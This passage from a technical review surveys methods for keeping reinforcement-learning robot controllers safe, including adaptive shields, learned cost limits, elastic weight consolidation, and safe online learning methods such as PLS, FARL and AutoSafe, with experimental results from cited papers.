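The tests compared the adaptive shield with a fixed one in four simulated settings, one of them in two versions, with three training runs each. Neither shield allowed any crashes. The scores are for performance after training, and higher is better.

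| Simulated task | Crashes in training without a shield | Score, no shield | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
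| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Adapting the shield recovered much of the performance lost with the fixed shield, and it made the search for the bridge possible. Shielding added less than 15% to the training time.

The proof assumes that θ and φ stay constant, so it would not cover brakes that wear out during use. In most of the tests, conditions could differ between episodes, and the shield started each episode with fresh bounds and a new risk allowance of one in ten million. These allowances add up just as the limits from daily tests do. For a fleet of 10,000 robots that each ran ten episodes a day, they would add up to 1 after 100 days.

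Corsi and colleagues address a different kind of change, in which the robot's behaviour is known but the obstacles are not. Their simulated robot sees only a small square around itself, which they divide into a grid. Even the coarsest grid has 400 cells, and so 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles. That is too many to prepare for one by one, so they compute one shield for each cell in advance, which took between 3 and 19 minutes depending on the grid. At each step the robot combines the shields for the cells where it sees obstacles and removes any dead ends. It treats everything outside the square as an obstacle, so that it never enters a state that the next shield can't handle.

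The combined shields are safe by construction and were up to five times faster to compute than new ones. However, each update took between a fraction of a second and several seconds on average, while the robot's control step was 0.1 seconds. At top speed, the robot would cross from the centre of its visible square to the edge in 2.5 seconds, so it would have to wait for its shield or drive much more slowly. The method also assumes that the obstacles don't move, and the robot sometimes got stuck.

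The shield of Georgescu and colleagues can rewrite its own rules. When the system observes something that violates an assumption, it pauses and weakens that assumption. It then checks whether it can still meet all its guarantees, and if not, it weakens one of those too. In the mine, high water and methane eventually occur together, so the rule "pump when the water is high" becomes "pump when the water is high and there is no methane".

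With this shield, the pump controller obeyed the rules in every evaluation episode, whereas it broke them at least once per episode with a fixed shield that let the policy decide whenever the rules conflicted. In Seaquest, the repaired shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every evaluation episode, although the average reward fell from 225 in training to 59.

Georgescu and colleagues scored the pump controllers against the repaired rules, so these perfect scores do not show that the original rules held. The requirement to pump whenever the water is high did not survive, and the shield enforced a weaker one. Someone also had to decide that an explosion is worse than a flood, because logic alone did not determine which rule to weaken. The repair starts only after the system has observed a violated assumption, which would be too late for a cart that discovers a wet floor by failing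 to stop.

More recent designs learn the model itself on site. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range of possible models from data and blocks any policy that is unsafe under at least one of them. If its assumptions hold, the system is safe with high confidence throughout learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the policy together while the system runs.

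### Does a shield hide forgetting?

Zhou, Yang and colleagues warn that a shield's frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy, such as one that has forgotten how to brake.

Training a policy with a shield can make this worse. When Feng and colleagues' shield overrode an action during training, the system carried out the safe replacement but recorded the policy's proposed action. If a train's policy proposes to accelerate towards the end of the track and the shield brakes instead, the training data will contain acceleration followed by a safe outcome, so the policy may never learn that accelerating there is dangerous.

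A defender of shields can reply that a warehouse robot whose shield always works is safe even if its policy constantly proposes to run people over, because only the robot's actions can hurt them. The policy may also learn from the shield. In the Seaquest evaluation, the repaired shield replaced only about 6% of actions, which Georgescu and colleagues take as a sign that the policy had learned the rules. The low rate could also mean that the submarine was seldom in danger.

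Shields can fail, and then the outcome depends on the policy. Suppose the shield fails in one of every 10,000 encounters with a person, and the policy alone would brake correctly 99% of the time. If the two fail independently, the robot endangers someone once in a million encounters. If the policy then forgets how to brake altogether, the risk rises a hundredfold, to once in 10,000, but the owner may still see no accidents for months. If the shield and the policy rely on the same camera, they will often fail together, and the risk may have been close to once in 10,000 from the start.

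The mine pump experiment comes closest to testing this. In training, the fixed shield produced perfect compliance. In the evaluation, it overrode 40% of actions, and when the rules conflicted and it left the decision to the policy, the policy broke the rules in every episode. A perfect record with a shield can therefore provide very little evidence about the policy itself. The experiment does not show that shielding made the policy worse, because a policy trained without a shield also broke the rules in every episode.

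The objection therefore doesn't undermine the shield's guarantee, but it is a good reason to test the policy separately. An owner can run the policy without the shield in a simulator and track how often the shield intervenes on site. Separate testing matters less if a fault in the shield cuts the power and stops the robot. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its policy may have to fly without the shield if the shield fails.

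### What a check on actions cannot enforce

A shield can enforce a rule only if the current state and the proposed action are enough to determine whether the rule is at risk of being broken. Some important properties cannot be checked this way.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must not drop a parcel and must eventually deliver it. A shield can prevent the drop, but it can't enforce eventual delivery, because no single action breaks that rule. However long the robot has delayed, it could still deliver the parcel later. The paper's method counts how often the robot has passed up a chance to make progress, and makes the useful actions more likely each time. Alternatively, the designer can set a deadline, such as ten minutes, which a shield can enforce by keeping the robot in states from which it can still arrive in time.

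Limits on averages have a similar problem, because no single unsafe action breaks them. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) converts such a limit into a check on each action. The check becomes stricter or looser depending on how much of the limit is left and on conditions such as traffic. In four driving simulations, this reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069 but did not eliminate collisions.

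Fair treatment is even harder to enforce. A shield that checks one encounter at a time cannot verify a rule like "Brake as early for people in dark suits as for everyone else", because that requires comparing many encounters. An owner has to test it by collecting records and comparing the groups.

For other properties, nobody can write down the safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. For a braking cart, that model comes from physics, but there is no comparable formula for whether an explanation of how locks work will help a locksmith or a burglar. A developer can train a second neural network to judge such answers, but then the limit again depends on learned weights.

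## Safety constraints a controller has learned

When designers can't write down the model that a shield needs, they can have the policy learn a safety limit from experience. The limit is then stored in the same weights as the policy's other skills, so any update to those weights can weaken it.

### Learning a limit from costs

Safe reinforcement learning usually looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep their cost within a limit:

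$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here J(π) and J_C(π) are the average total reward and cost of policy π, and d is the limit on J_C(π). For the warehouse robot, J might count deliveries, and J_C might count the moments when the robot moves too fast near a person.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price, ν, that the policy pays for cost:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \nu\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

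After each round of training, the method adds α(J_C(π) − d) to the penalty weight, where α is a step size, J_C(π) is the policy's expected cost and d is the limit on that cost. The weight never falls below zero. If α is 0.03 and the cost stays 10 over the limit, the weight rises by 0.3 per round until the penalty outweighs the reward gained from violations. The policy can break the limit before the weight has risen enough. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated four-legged robot that stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty weight.

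Their own method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), works out the trade-off afresh at every update. From recent experience with the current policy π_k, it predicts the reward and cost of similar policies and chooses

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]$$

subject to

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

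A is the extra reward from taking action a in state s instead of acting as π_k usually does, and A_C is the extra cost. 𝔼 averages over the states that π_k visits and the actions that π would take there. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one by limiting their KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, the update drops the reward objective and only reduces cost.

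Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy chosen in this way has a cost of at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest average change in cost, in any state, from acting as the new policy does. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is weak. In their simulations, CPO did much better than this and kept the cost close to the limit.

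### Why nothing holds the limit in place

Both methods measure cost only on the current task. If the warehouse robot moves to the cold store, the same policy may be far over the limit there. If it is, CPO's guarantee lapses until the policy has recovered, because the guarantee covers only updates for which some nearby policy meets the limit. After the move, neither formula includes the old warehouse, so neither method penalizes an update for making the robot dangerous there.

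The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for unsafe behavior, also depends on current conditions. A damaged robot that can only crawl never speeds, so its violations stay under the limit and the multiplier falls towards zero. After a repair, the robot can gain reward by speeding, with almost no penalty until the multiplier has risen again.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Researchers call the loss of earlier skills during new training catastrophic forgetting. A standard remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, EWC minimises

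$$E(w) = E_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{j} F_j \,\bigl(w_j - w_j^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2$$

The first term is the training loss on task B, the quantity that ordinary training would minimise alone. In the second, w_j is the current value of weight j, w_j with the superscript "old" is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_j is the weight's importance. For a policy, EWC estimates it by averaging over recorded states s_n and actions a_n:

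$$F_j \approx \underset{n}{\text{average}} \left[ \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial w_j} \right]^2$$

A weight is important if a small change in it would greatly alter the probability of the actions the policy took. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value and is stiffer for more important weights. If λ is 10, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss when its importance, F, is 10, but only 0.005 when F is 0.1.

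Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on sets of ten Atari video games, with one point for human-level play on each game. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1. With EWC, the networks learned several games, though they scored less than ten separate networks would have. EWC also underestimated the importance of some weights, so changes that should have had no effect according to F still lowered the score.

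For safety, the bigger problem is that F measures how much a weight affects the policy's actions, whether or not those actions are safe. If the old policy sped past people, EWC protects the speeding. The penalty is also soft, so a strong enough reward can override it, as Anisimov and colleagues point out. In their grid worlds, policies trained with EWC lost some safe behaviour.

### A cheetah, an ant and a coffee mug

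Coursey and colleagues tested how well learned limits survive in three simulated settings:

- The cheetah is a two-legged robot that earns reward for running but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 3.21 m/s. It trains undamaged, then without its back leg, undamaged again, without its front leg, without its back leg, undamaged, without its front leg and finally undamaged. Each stage lasts a million steps.
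- The ant has four legs and a limit of 2.62 m/s. It follows the same sequence but loses both back legs or both front legs.
- A robot arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three. Each stage lasts two million steps. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat.

Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods, with five training runs each. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method, optimises only reward. Three methods are designed for safety: CPO, the Lagrangian method, and a version of the Lagrangian method that uses a PID controller to adjust the penalty faster. EWC and replay are designed to prevent forgetting; replay does this by mixing old experience into each update. The researchers developed the other two methods themselves. Safe EWC subtracts five times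 the cost from the reward and then applies EWC, while Cost-Fisher EWC changes how EWC measures each weight's importance.

In the table, cost is the total recorded during training on each visit to a task, so it can be compared only within a column. Forgetting is the share of what the robot had learned that was missing when it returned to a task. The cheetah and ant figures use reward, and the arm figures use success. A negative number means the robot did better on its return.

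| Method | Cheetah: cost | Cheetah: forgetting | Ant: cost | Ant: forgetting | Arm: cost | Arm: forgetting | Arm: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 0.24 | 9,181 | 0.02 | 112,210 | 0.44 | 89% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 886 | 0.30 | 68,818 | 0.56 | 85% |
| Lagrangian | 831 | 0.28 | 1,010 | 0.00 | 55,758 | 0.03 | 12% |
| Lagrangian with PID | 577 | 0.24 | 801 | 0.01 | 18,057 | −0.62 | 1% |
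| EWC | 6,423 | 0.24 | 11,062 | 0.01 | 130,253 | 0.37 | 88% |
| Replay | 667 | 0.17 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 312 | 0.05 | 25,014 | 0.07 | 14% |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 6,294 | 0.22 | 11,209 | 0.01 | 126,259 | 0.51 | 79% |

Replay ran out of memory in the two larger settings. It rarely broke the speed limit on the cheetah task, but this is weak evidence that it preserves safety, because it earned only a quarter of PPO's reward and a cheetah that runs slowly rarely exceeds the limit.

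Ordinary EWC did not take the limit into account. Its cost on the cheetah was 6,423, and including the cost in the reward reduced this to 393. Almost all of the difference came from the undamaged body, where the cost fell from 17,594 to 433, because a cheetah with a missing leg seldom ran fast enough to break the limit. EWC also did no better than PPO at preserving the cheetah's ability to run, as their forgetting scores were the same. On the ant and the arm, EWC forgot somewhat less than PPO but had a higher cost.

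Safe EWC works well on the cheetah partly because its penalty suits the task. The cheetah's reward per step is roughly its speed in metres per second. Speeding subtracts 5 from that reward, so the cheetah would gain from speeding only above about 8.2 m/s. On the mug task, the same penalty factor subtracts 450 at every step while the mug lies flat, and Safe EWC succeeded only 14% of the time, against 85% for CPO. An arm that hardly attempts its task knocks over few mugs and has little skill to forget, so its cost and forgetting scores look good. On the button task, however, Safe EWC had five times CPO's cost and succeeded 39% of the time, while CPO always succeeded.

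Achiam and colleagues had already found it hard to choose a fixed penalty. In one of their tasks, robots trained with a penalty factor of 1 ignored the cost, and robots trained with a factor of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

### Violations jump when the task changes

The arm must keep the mug upright whether reaching for the tap, the button or the drawer. But when Coursey and colleagues switched CPO from the tap task to the button task, its cost rose sharply. The cost rose sharply again when the button task returned, even though the arm had already practised pushing the button with a mug in the way.

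Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety limit when the reward changes. The jump on the first visit could instead be a failure of transfer, because reaching for a button takes the arm along new paths, where the movements that protected the mug near the tap may not work. The jump on the return visit is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already trained on that task.

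In either case, the policy's weights produce movements that kept the mug upright under earlier conditions. New training changes those movements, and the policy has no separate rule about mugs that it could keep from one task to the next.

Safe EWC showed no such jump, but it seldom completed the task, so its arm may have spent less time near the mug. The published costs also cover only the task being trained at the time, so they cannot fully distinguish forgetting from a failure to transfer.

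### Why protecting the "safe" weights failed

Cost-Fisher EWC was an attempt to preserve safe behaviour without changing the reward. To calculate each weight's importance, it scales the contribution of sample n by 1/(c_n + 1), where c_n is the sample's cost. A sample with no cost counts in full, while one with the mug lying flat has a cost of 90 and counts for 1/91. Weights that are important for low-cost behaviour should therefore change little, while those important only for violations can change more freely.

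The method was about as unsafe as ordinary EWC in all three settings. On the arm, it also forgot more and succeeded less often. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting a network forget its unsafe weights does not make it safe. One reason is that the method still trains on reward alone, so nothing steers the freed weights towards safe behaviour. On the cheetah, the reward steers them towards speed.

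The formula also makes little difference on the cheetah, where each sample has a cost of either 0 or 1. A speeding sample still counts half as much as a safe one, so the method continues to protect speeding behavior. A running robot is also unlikely to have separate weights for safety, since the weights that keep it balanced also help set its speed.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding five times the cost directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results on the cheetah matched those of ordinary EWC to the last published digit. The added term probably had no effect at all, though Coursey and colleagues suggest that it was too weak compared with the other terms. A recorded cost is a fixed number that does not depend on the current weights, so adding it to the loss does not change how training updates them. Subtracting the cost from the reward works because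 it lowers the score of the actions that led to the violation.

### Cases in which little was lost

Most methods forgot very little on the ant. When switched back to the undamaged body, every method except CPO earned more reward than at the end of its previous period on that body. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier comparison of CPO, EWC and Safe EWC, found the same pattern. With EWC, reward on the undamaged ant was about five times as high after the switch back as at the end of the previous period.

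The ant learned slowly, and most methods came close to their best performance only near the end of the sequence, so practice with missing legs still taught it something useful. The cheetah mastered each body on the first visit, so it had more skill to lose. A robot that has passed its tests before release should resemble the cheetah in this respect.

The size of the change matters too. Coursey and colleagues (2025) removed legs from the robot because a single policy could handle every version of it under milder changes, such as a different mass or friction. A learned limit may well survive these milder changes.

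A controller that forgets a skill may still stay within its safety limit. In the same study, CPO lost 47% of its reward when it returned to the undamaged cheetah, but its cost there was only 787, compared with 25,044 for EWC. A robot that has forgotten how to run does not break a speed limit. Other skills are needed for safety. An arm that has forgotten how to move precisely will knock over mugs, and the warehouse robot would be dangerous if it forgot how to brake, though not if it forgot how to drive.

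### Keeping the cost in the training

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) obtained better results on a real industrial arm. The arm had to reach a target and stay there without turning either of two joints to its safety limit. They trained the policy in simulation on four targets, with widely varied joint behaviour and sensor noise. The policy then adapted on the real arm to one target at a time, with ten updates per target.

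When the policy adapted for reward alone, the arm sped up, overshot the target and hit its joint limits, and further training did not correct this. Adding EWC did not help. When the policy adapted for both reward and cost, it stayed within the original cost limit on average. EWC helped in that case by preserving performance on the other targets, although it slowed adaptation.

Adaptation also made the arm safer than it had been at release, since the original policy hit the joint limits on some targets. In a second task, grasping a box, success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average collision cost fell to zero. Josifovski and colleagues assume that conditions on site stay within the range the simulation covered. The cold store would meet that assumption only if the simulation had included ice.

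These results agree with the cheetah experiments. EWC can help preserve a limit that the policy has learned from costs, but it does not replace training on costs.

EWC can be weak even against ordinary forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to park in spaces at four angles, one after another. By the end, success on the earlier angles had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points with plain PPO and by 76 to 82 points with EWC, depending on the settings.

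An algorithm that kept its last million steps of experience and continued to train on them forgot much later. It parked well at the first angle until about step 1.25 million, by which time it had discarded half of the data from that angle. Nolle and colleagues counted crashes and failures to park in time together, so their figures do not show how much of the decline was in safety.

Replaying old experience could help preserve a safety limit, as long as the old safety labels are still correct. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking those labels against current conditions. A record from the dry warehouse would label braking at 3 m as safe, which is wrong on ice.

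### How far the results apply

Coursey and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, with limits on average cost rather than hard limits. The results vary widely between runs and tasks. On the arm, PPO's cost averaged 112,210 with a standard deviation of 245,724, so small differences between methods there mean little. They tuned each method on shorter training runs and used the same penalty factor for Safe EWC in every setting. A better factor might have raised Safe EWC's success on the mug task.

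EWC also needs a signal at each change, because it has to save the old weights and their importance before training on the new task begins. With gradual wear, there is no obvious time to save them.

Tomashevskiy's LILAC+ system adjusts safety limits to the conditions, and detects and forecasts changes in those conditions itself. It also makes the agent more cautious when conditions seem to be changing faster than the agent can adapt. In a simulated motorway merge, LILAC+ broke safety limits less often than methods with fixed constraints, but this result depends on estimating the conditions correctly.

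Outside a simulator, which reports every degree of the mug's tilt, the robot also needs a way to measure the cost. If the warehouse robot's detector misses someone in a padded suit, the robot records no cost when it speeds past them. Further training on that record would teach it that speeding there is safe.

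## Safety while the robot is still learning

A policy that learns a safety limit from penalties for unsafe actions has to take some unsafe actions first. When a robot keeps learning on site, those actions can include collisions with real people and objects. The risk can be especially high just after the robot switches from offline to online learning, because its performance often falls before it improves.

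### Why a trained policy gets worse at first

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each action, meaning the return that the agent can expect after taking it. Suppose action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′. Training then moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum covers every action available in s′, including actions that never occur in the recorded data. The network can only extrapolate values for those actions. Suppose an arm learns to push a glass across a table from recordings at 5 to 10 cm/s, in which faster pushes earned more reward. The network may extend the trend and predict a still higher value for 30 cm/s. The glass tips over at that speed, but the recordings contain no example of this.

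Taking the maximum makes this worse, because it favours estimates that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.1 on average, so the policy will usually choose that action over a familiar one worth 6. The inflated figure also raises the estimates for earlier states.

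During offline training, the robot never carries out the action, so the error in its estimate stays. On site, it tries the fast push, breaks the glass and corrects the estimate. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *Failure-Aware RL* that standard online methods often lose much of their performance when they take over from offline training.

Offline methods often keep the policy close to the recorded actions, or deliberately estimate low values for unfamiliar ones. Estimates that are too low can also make performance drop once the robot starts learning on site. For example, a good action may be worth 6 but have an estimate of 3. If the robot tries another action and measures its value as 4, the worse action will look better, and the robot will prefer it until it measures the good one again.

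Exploration adds risk even when the estimates are right. A policy that learns online usually adds some randomness to its actions so that it can discover better ones. If an arm passes a vase at an average distance of 1 cm, with a random spread of 0.5 cm, it will hit the vase on about 2.3% of passes. Over 50 passes, the chance of at least one hit is 68%.

Algorithms designed for safety don't necessarily prevent the drop. Li and colleagues took policies trained offline for four simulated tasks and continued their training with three constrained methods, CPO, P3O and a Lagrangian method. On a task where the robot must push a puck to a target without letting it leave the workspace, CPO finished with an average return of 156, P3O with 95 and the Lagrangian method with 421. Li and colleagues' own method finished with 4,594. They suspect that the constrained methods pull the policy away from what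 it learned offline.

A policy can also break its cost limit before it has learned anything on site. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) tested six methods that learn to stay within a cost limit from recorded data alone. On nine simulated movement tasks with a limit of 20 on the average total cost, every method exceeded the limit at least once, and one reached 27 times the limit. Predicting a new policy's cost from old recordings is hard.

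### Growing a safe set

A cautious robot can start from a small set of states that it has good evidence are safe, and extend that set in small steps. In the cold store, these could be patches of floor where the robot has measured enough grip. Grip rarely changes much over a few centimetres, so the robot can test the edge of a neighbouring patch and add that patch if the result is good. The robot also has to be able to get back, because a patch at the bottom of an icy ramp may be safe to stand on but impossible to leave.

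Wachi and colleagues apply this idea to a policy's settings instead of a robot's states. Their method, PLS, trains a policy offline that takes a target total reward and a target total cost as extra inputs. The actual totals often differ from these targets, so PLS measures them on site.

1. It starts with a pair of targets modest enough that the policy is known to meet the cost limit b.
2. It runs the policy and records the total cost. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, uses the results to estimate the cost for every pair of targets, with an upper and a lower bound.
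3. It adds a new pair z′ to the safe set if some safe pair z is close enough:

$$u(z) + L \cdot d(z, z') \le b$$

Here u(z) is the upper bound on the cost at z, d is the distance between the pairs, and L is the fastest rate at which the cost can change with distance. The method next tries the safe pair with the most uncertain cost among those that could help extend the safe set. Once little uncertainty remains, it searches the safe set for the highest reward.

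With a limit of 20, an upper bound of 14 and an L of 2, every pair within a distance of 3 is safe. If more measurements lower the bound to 10, the distance grows to 5.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − Δ, every policy that runs meets the limit on average cost, from the first round to the last. The proof works because PLS becomes stricter with each round. In round j it calculates the bounds at this many standard deviations from the estimate:

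$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{|Z| \, j^2 \pi^2}{6 \Delta}}$$

|Z| is the number of pairs. With 100 pairs and a Δ of 5%, α is 4.0 in the first round and 5.6 in the fiftieth. The bounds themselves never loosen, because PLS keeps the tightest ones it has found so far. The share of the risk that each round uses up shrinks in proportion to 1/j², so even infinitely many rounds use no more than Δ. The warehouse robot that retrains every night could divide its risk in the same way, instead of allowing 1% every day. It would then need a stricter test each morning, with more trials.

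The proof assumes that the first pair is safe, that L is correct, that the statistical model fits and that the site doesn't change during the search. In the nine simulated tasks, PLS was the only method that always met the limit, though Wachi and colleagues warn that a few unsafe runs may occur in practice. The limit applies to an average, so a single run can exceed it.

PLS never changes the network's weights on site, so an owner can restore the original behaviour by restoring the original targets. But fixed weights also prevent the robot from learning a skill that the offline policy lacks.

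### Predicting a failure and switching to recovery

FARL, a method by Li and colleagues, retrains the policy on site. It aims to prevent failures that need a person to intervene, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

Before release, operators record successful attempts, recoveries from near-failures, and failures. FARL uses these recordings to train a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions). On site, the robot repeats four steps.

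1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model predicts the next H steps, assuming that the task policy continues to act, and estimates the risk:

$$C_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma_{risk}^{\,i} \; P(\text{failure } i \text{ steps from now})$$

3. If C_H is at most a threshold ε, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.
4. The task policy learns from the action that the robot actually carried out.

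Suppose the world model predicts no chance of failure now, 5% at the next step and 20% at the one after. With γ_risk at 0.9, the risk is 0.045 + 0.162 = 0.207. If the threshold is 0.1, the recovery policy takes over.

FARL's recovery policy and world model stay fixed during online learning, according to the project page of Li and colleagues. Updates to the task policy therefore cannot erase what these two networks have learned about failures. In this respect they resemble a shield, but engineers usually write a shield's model, whereas FARL learns its model from examples.

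Li and colleagues tested FARL with a Franka robot arm on three tasks:

- pushing an object to a target behind a wall without touching the wall, as if the object were fragile;
- pushing an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving at random;
- kicking a ball towards a target on uneven turf without letting it cross a boundary.

Recording the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The arm then learned online for 50 attempts at each task, once with FARL and once with the same learning method but no protection. FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average. It is not entirely clear what counts as one failure. The paper's chart shows the number of failing pairs of state and action, so a long collision could count several times, but the project page describes the totals as failures that required intervention.

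Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3%, which matches FARL's average rise from its own starting scores. By the same calculation, the unprotected method improved by 15.0%, though it started lower on all three tasks. FARL finished higher on two tasks and slightly lower on the wall task. The experiments are therefore better evidence that FARL prevents failures than that it speeds up learning.

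In simulation, Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the method. One variant used an older failure predictor, which estimates risk without simulating the next steps. Another used the world model, instead of a recovery policy, to plan a way out of danger. The table shows the average number of attempts with a failure during a million steps of online learning.

| Simulated task | FARL | Older failure predictor | Planning instead of recovery policy |
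|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball into a goal within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

FARL reduced these failures by an average of 43.6% compared with unprotected learning, but hundreds or thousands still occurred per task. The method doesn't guarantee a limit on their number. Li and colleagues prove a theorem only about reward, under the assumption that the recovery policy usually finds a safe action.

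The world model also accounts only for the kinds of failure in its training data. For the real robot, those were failures that someone had thought to demonstrate. As the task policy learns, it may take actions that no demonstration covered, which could make the fixed world model less reliable. The system also made only about five decisions per second, so an arm moving at 30 cm/s would travel about 6 cm between checks.

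### Blending in a safety controller

A sudden switch to a safe action protects the robot, but it can slow down learning. The result of the switch is the same whether the policy proposed to cross the boundary by a millimetre or at full speed, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose a gradual transition instead. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the action of the learning policy with that of a fixed safety controller:

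$$a = (1 - \lambda)\, a_{policy} + \lambda\, a_{safe}$$

The weight λ depends on the remaining safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}$$

A larger p makes the safety controller step in later. With half the margin left, λ is 0.38 if p is 1, but practically zero if p is 25. With p at 25, λ is still only 0.08 when a tenth of the margin is left. The mixing also multiplies the random part of the action by 1 − λ, so the robot explores less as it approaches the boundary. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the safety controller has full control.

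The guarantee comes from this last rule, not the blending. Suppose a car is heading for a tree, the policy steers left, and the safety controller steers right. Averaging the two actions would send the car into the tree, even though either action alone would avoid it. Cao and colleagues derive their formula for cases where the margin varies roughly linearly between the two actions, which is not true of the car.

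Engineers calculate the safety controller and its safe region before release, as in the Simplex architecture. Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a Simplex switch that used the same safety controller, and with AdaLam, an earlier method that also blends actions but has no full takeover at the boundary. The table gives the number of safety violations per training run, averaged over five runs of each method.

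| Simulated task | No protection | Simplex switch | AdaLam | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 74 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Dosing insulin | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 2,437 | 50 | 47,150 | 0 |
| Walking on four legs over uneven ground | 1,896 | 0.2 | 961 | 0 |

AutoSafe also learned far more than the Simplex version on the quadrotor, with an average return of 741 against 17.5. In a separate cart-pole test, the task was to hold the cart 10 or 20 cm to one side of the centre, but the safety controller steered it to the centre. With hard switching, the frequency of interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, while with blending the policy relied on the safety controller less and less.

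The zeros in the table need qualification. For insulin, the permitted blood glucose ranged from 10 to 1,000, presumably in mg/dl. The iLet pump stops its automatic doses at 60 mg/dl, so a patient could be seriously harmed long before this test recorded a violation. For the quadrotor and the walking robot, AutoSafe gave the safety controller full control well before the system reached the edge of the region that the calculation had certified. When it waited until the edge, each of these two tasks had about one violation per training run. In theory there should have been none, but the calculation uses a linear model that leaves out part of the real dynamics, which may explain the difference.

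AutoSafe also lets the learner adjust p to earn more reward. In the cart-pole tests, p rose when the task conflicted with the safety controller, so the controller stepped in later. The learner was mildly loosening its own limits, but it cannot change the rule that hands over control at the boundary. AdaLam has no such rule and adjusts its blend only for performance. Cao and colleagues found that AdaLam's violations rose sharply as the weight of its safety controller fell.

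Cao and colleagues also ran AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole, a cart that moves to keep a hinged pole upright. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, controlled the cart 50 times per second, while a workstation retrained the policy and periodically sent new weights. They report that the system operated safely and kept improving over three runs. If we count each run as one trial, even three runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the method works on modest hardware than that it is safe.

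### The loss of the X-15

In 1967, an adaptive controller contributed to a fatal accident in the X-15, an experimental rocket plane. A B-52 bomber released the plane at 45,000 feet, and it could then climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for its tail to push against. As it descended into thicker air, a tail movement that had almost no effect at the top could turn the aircraft violently.

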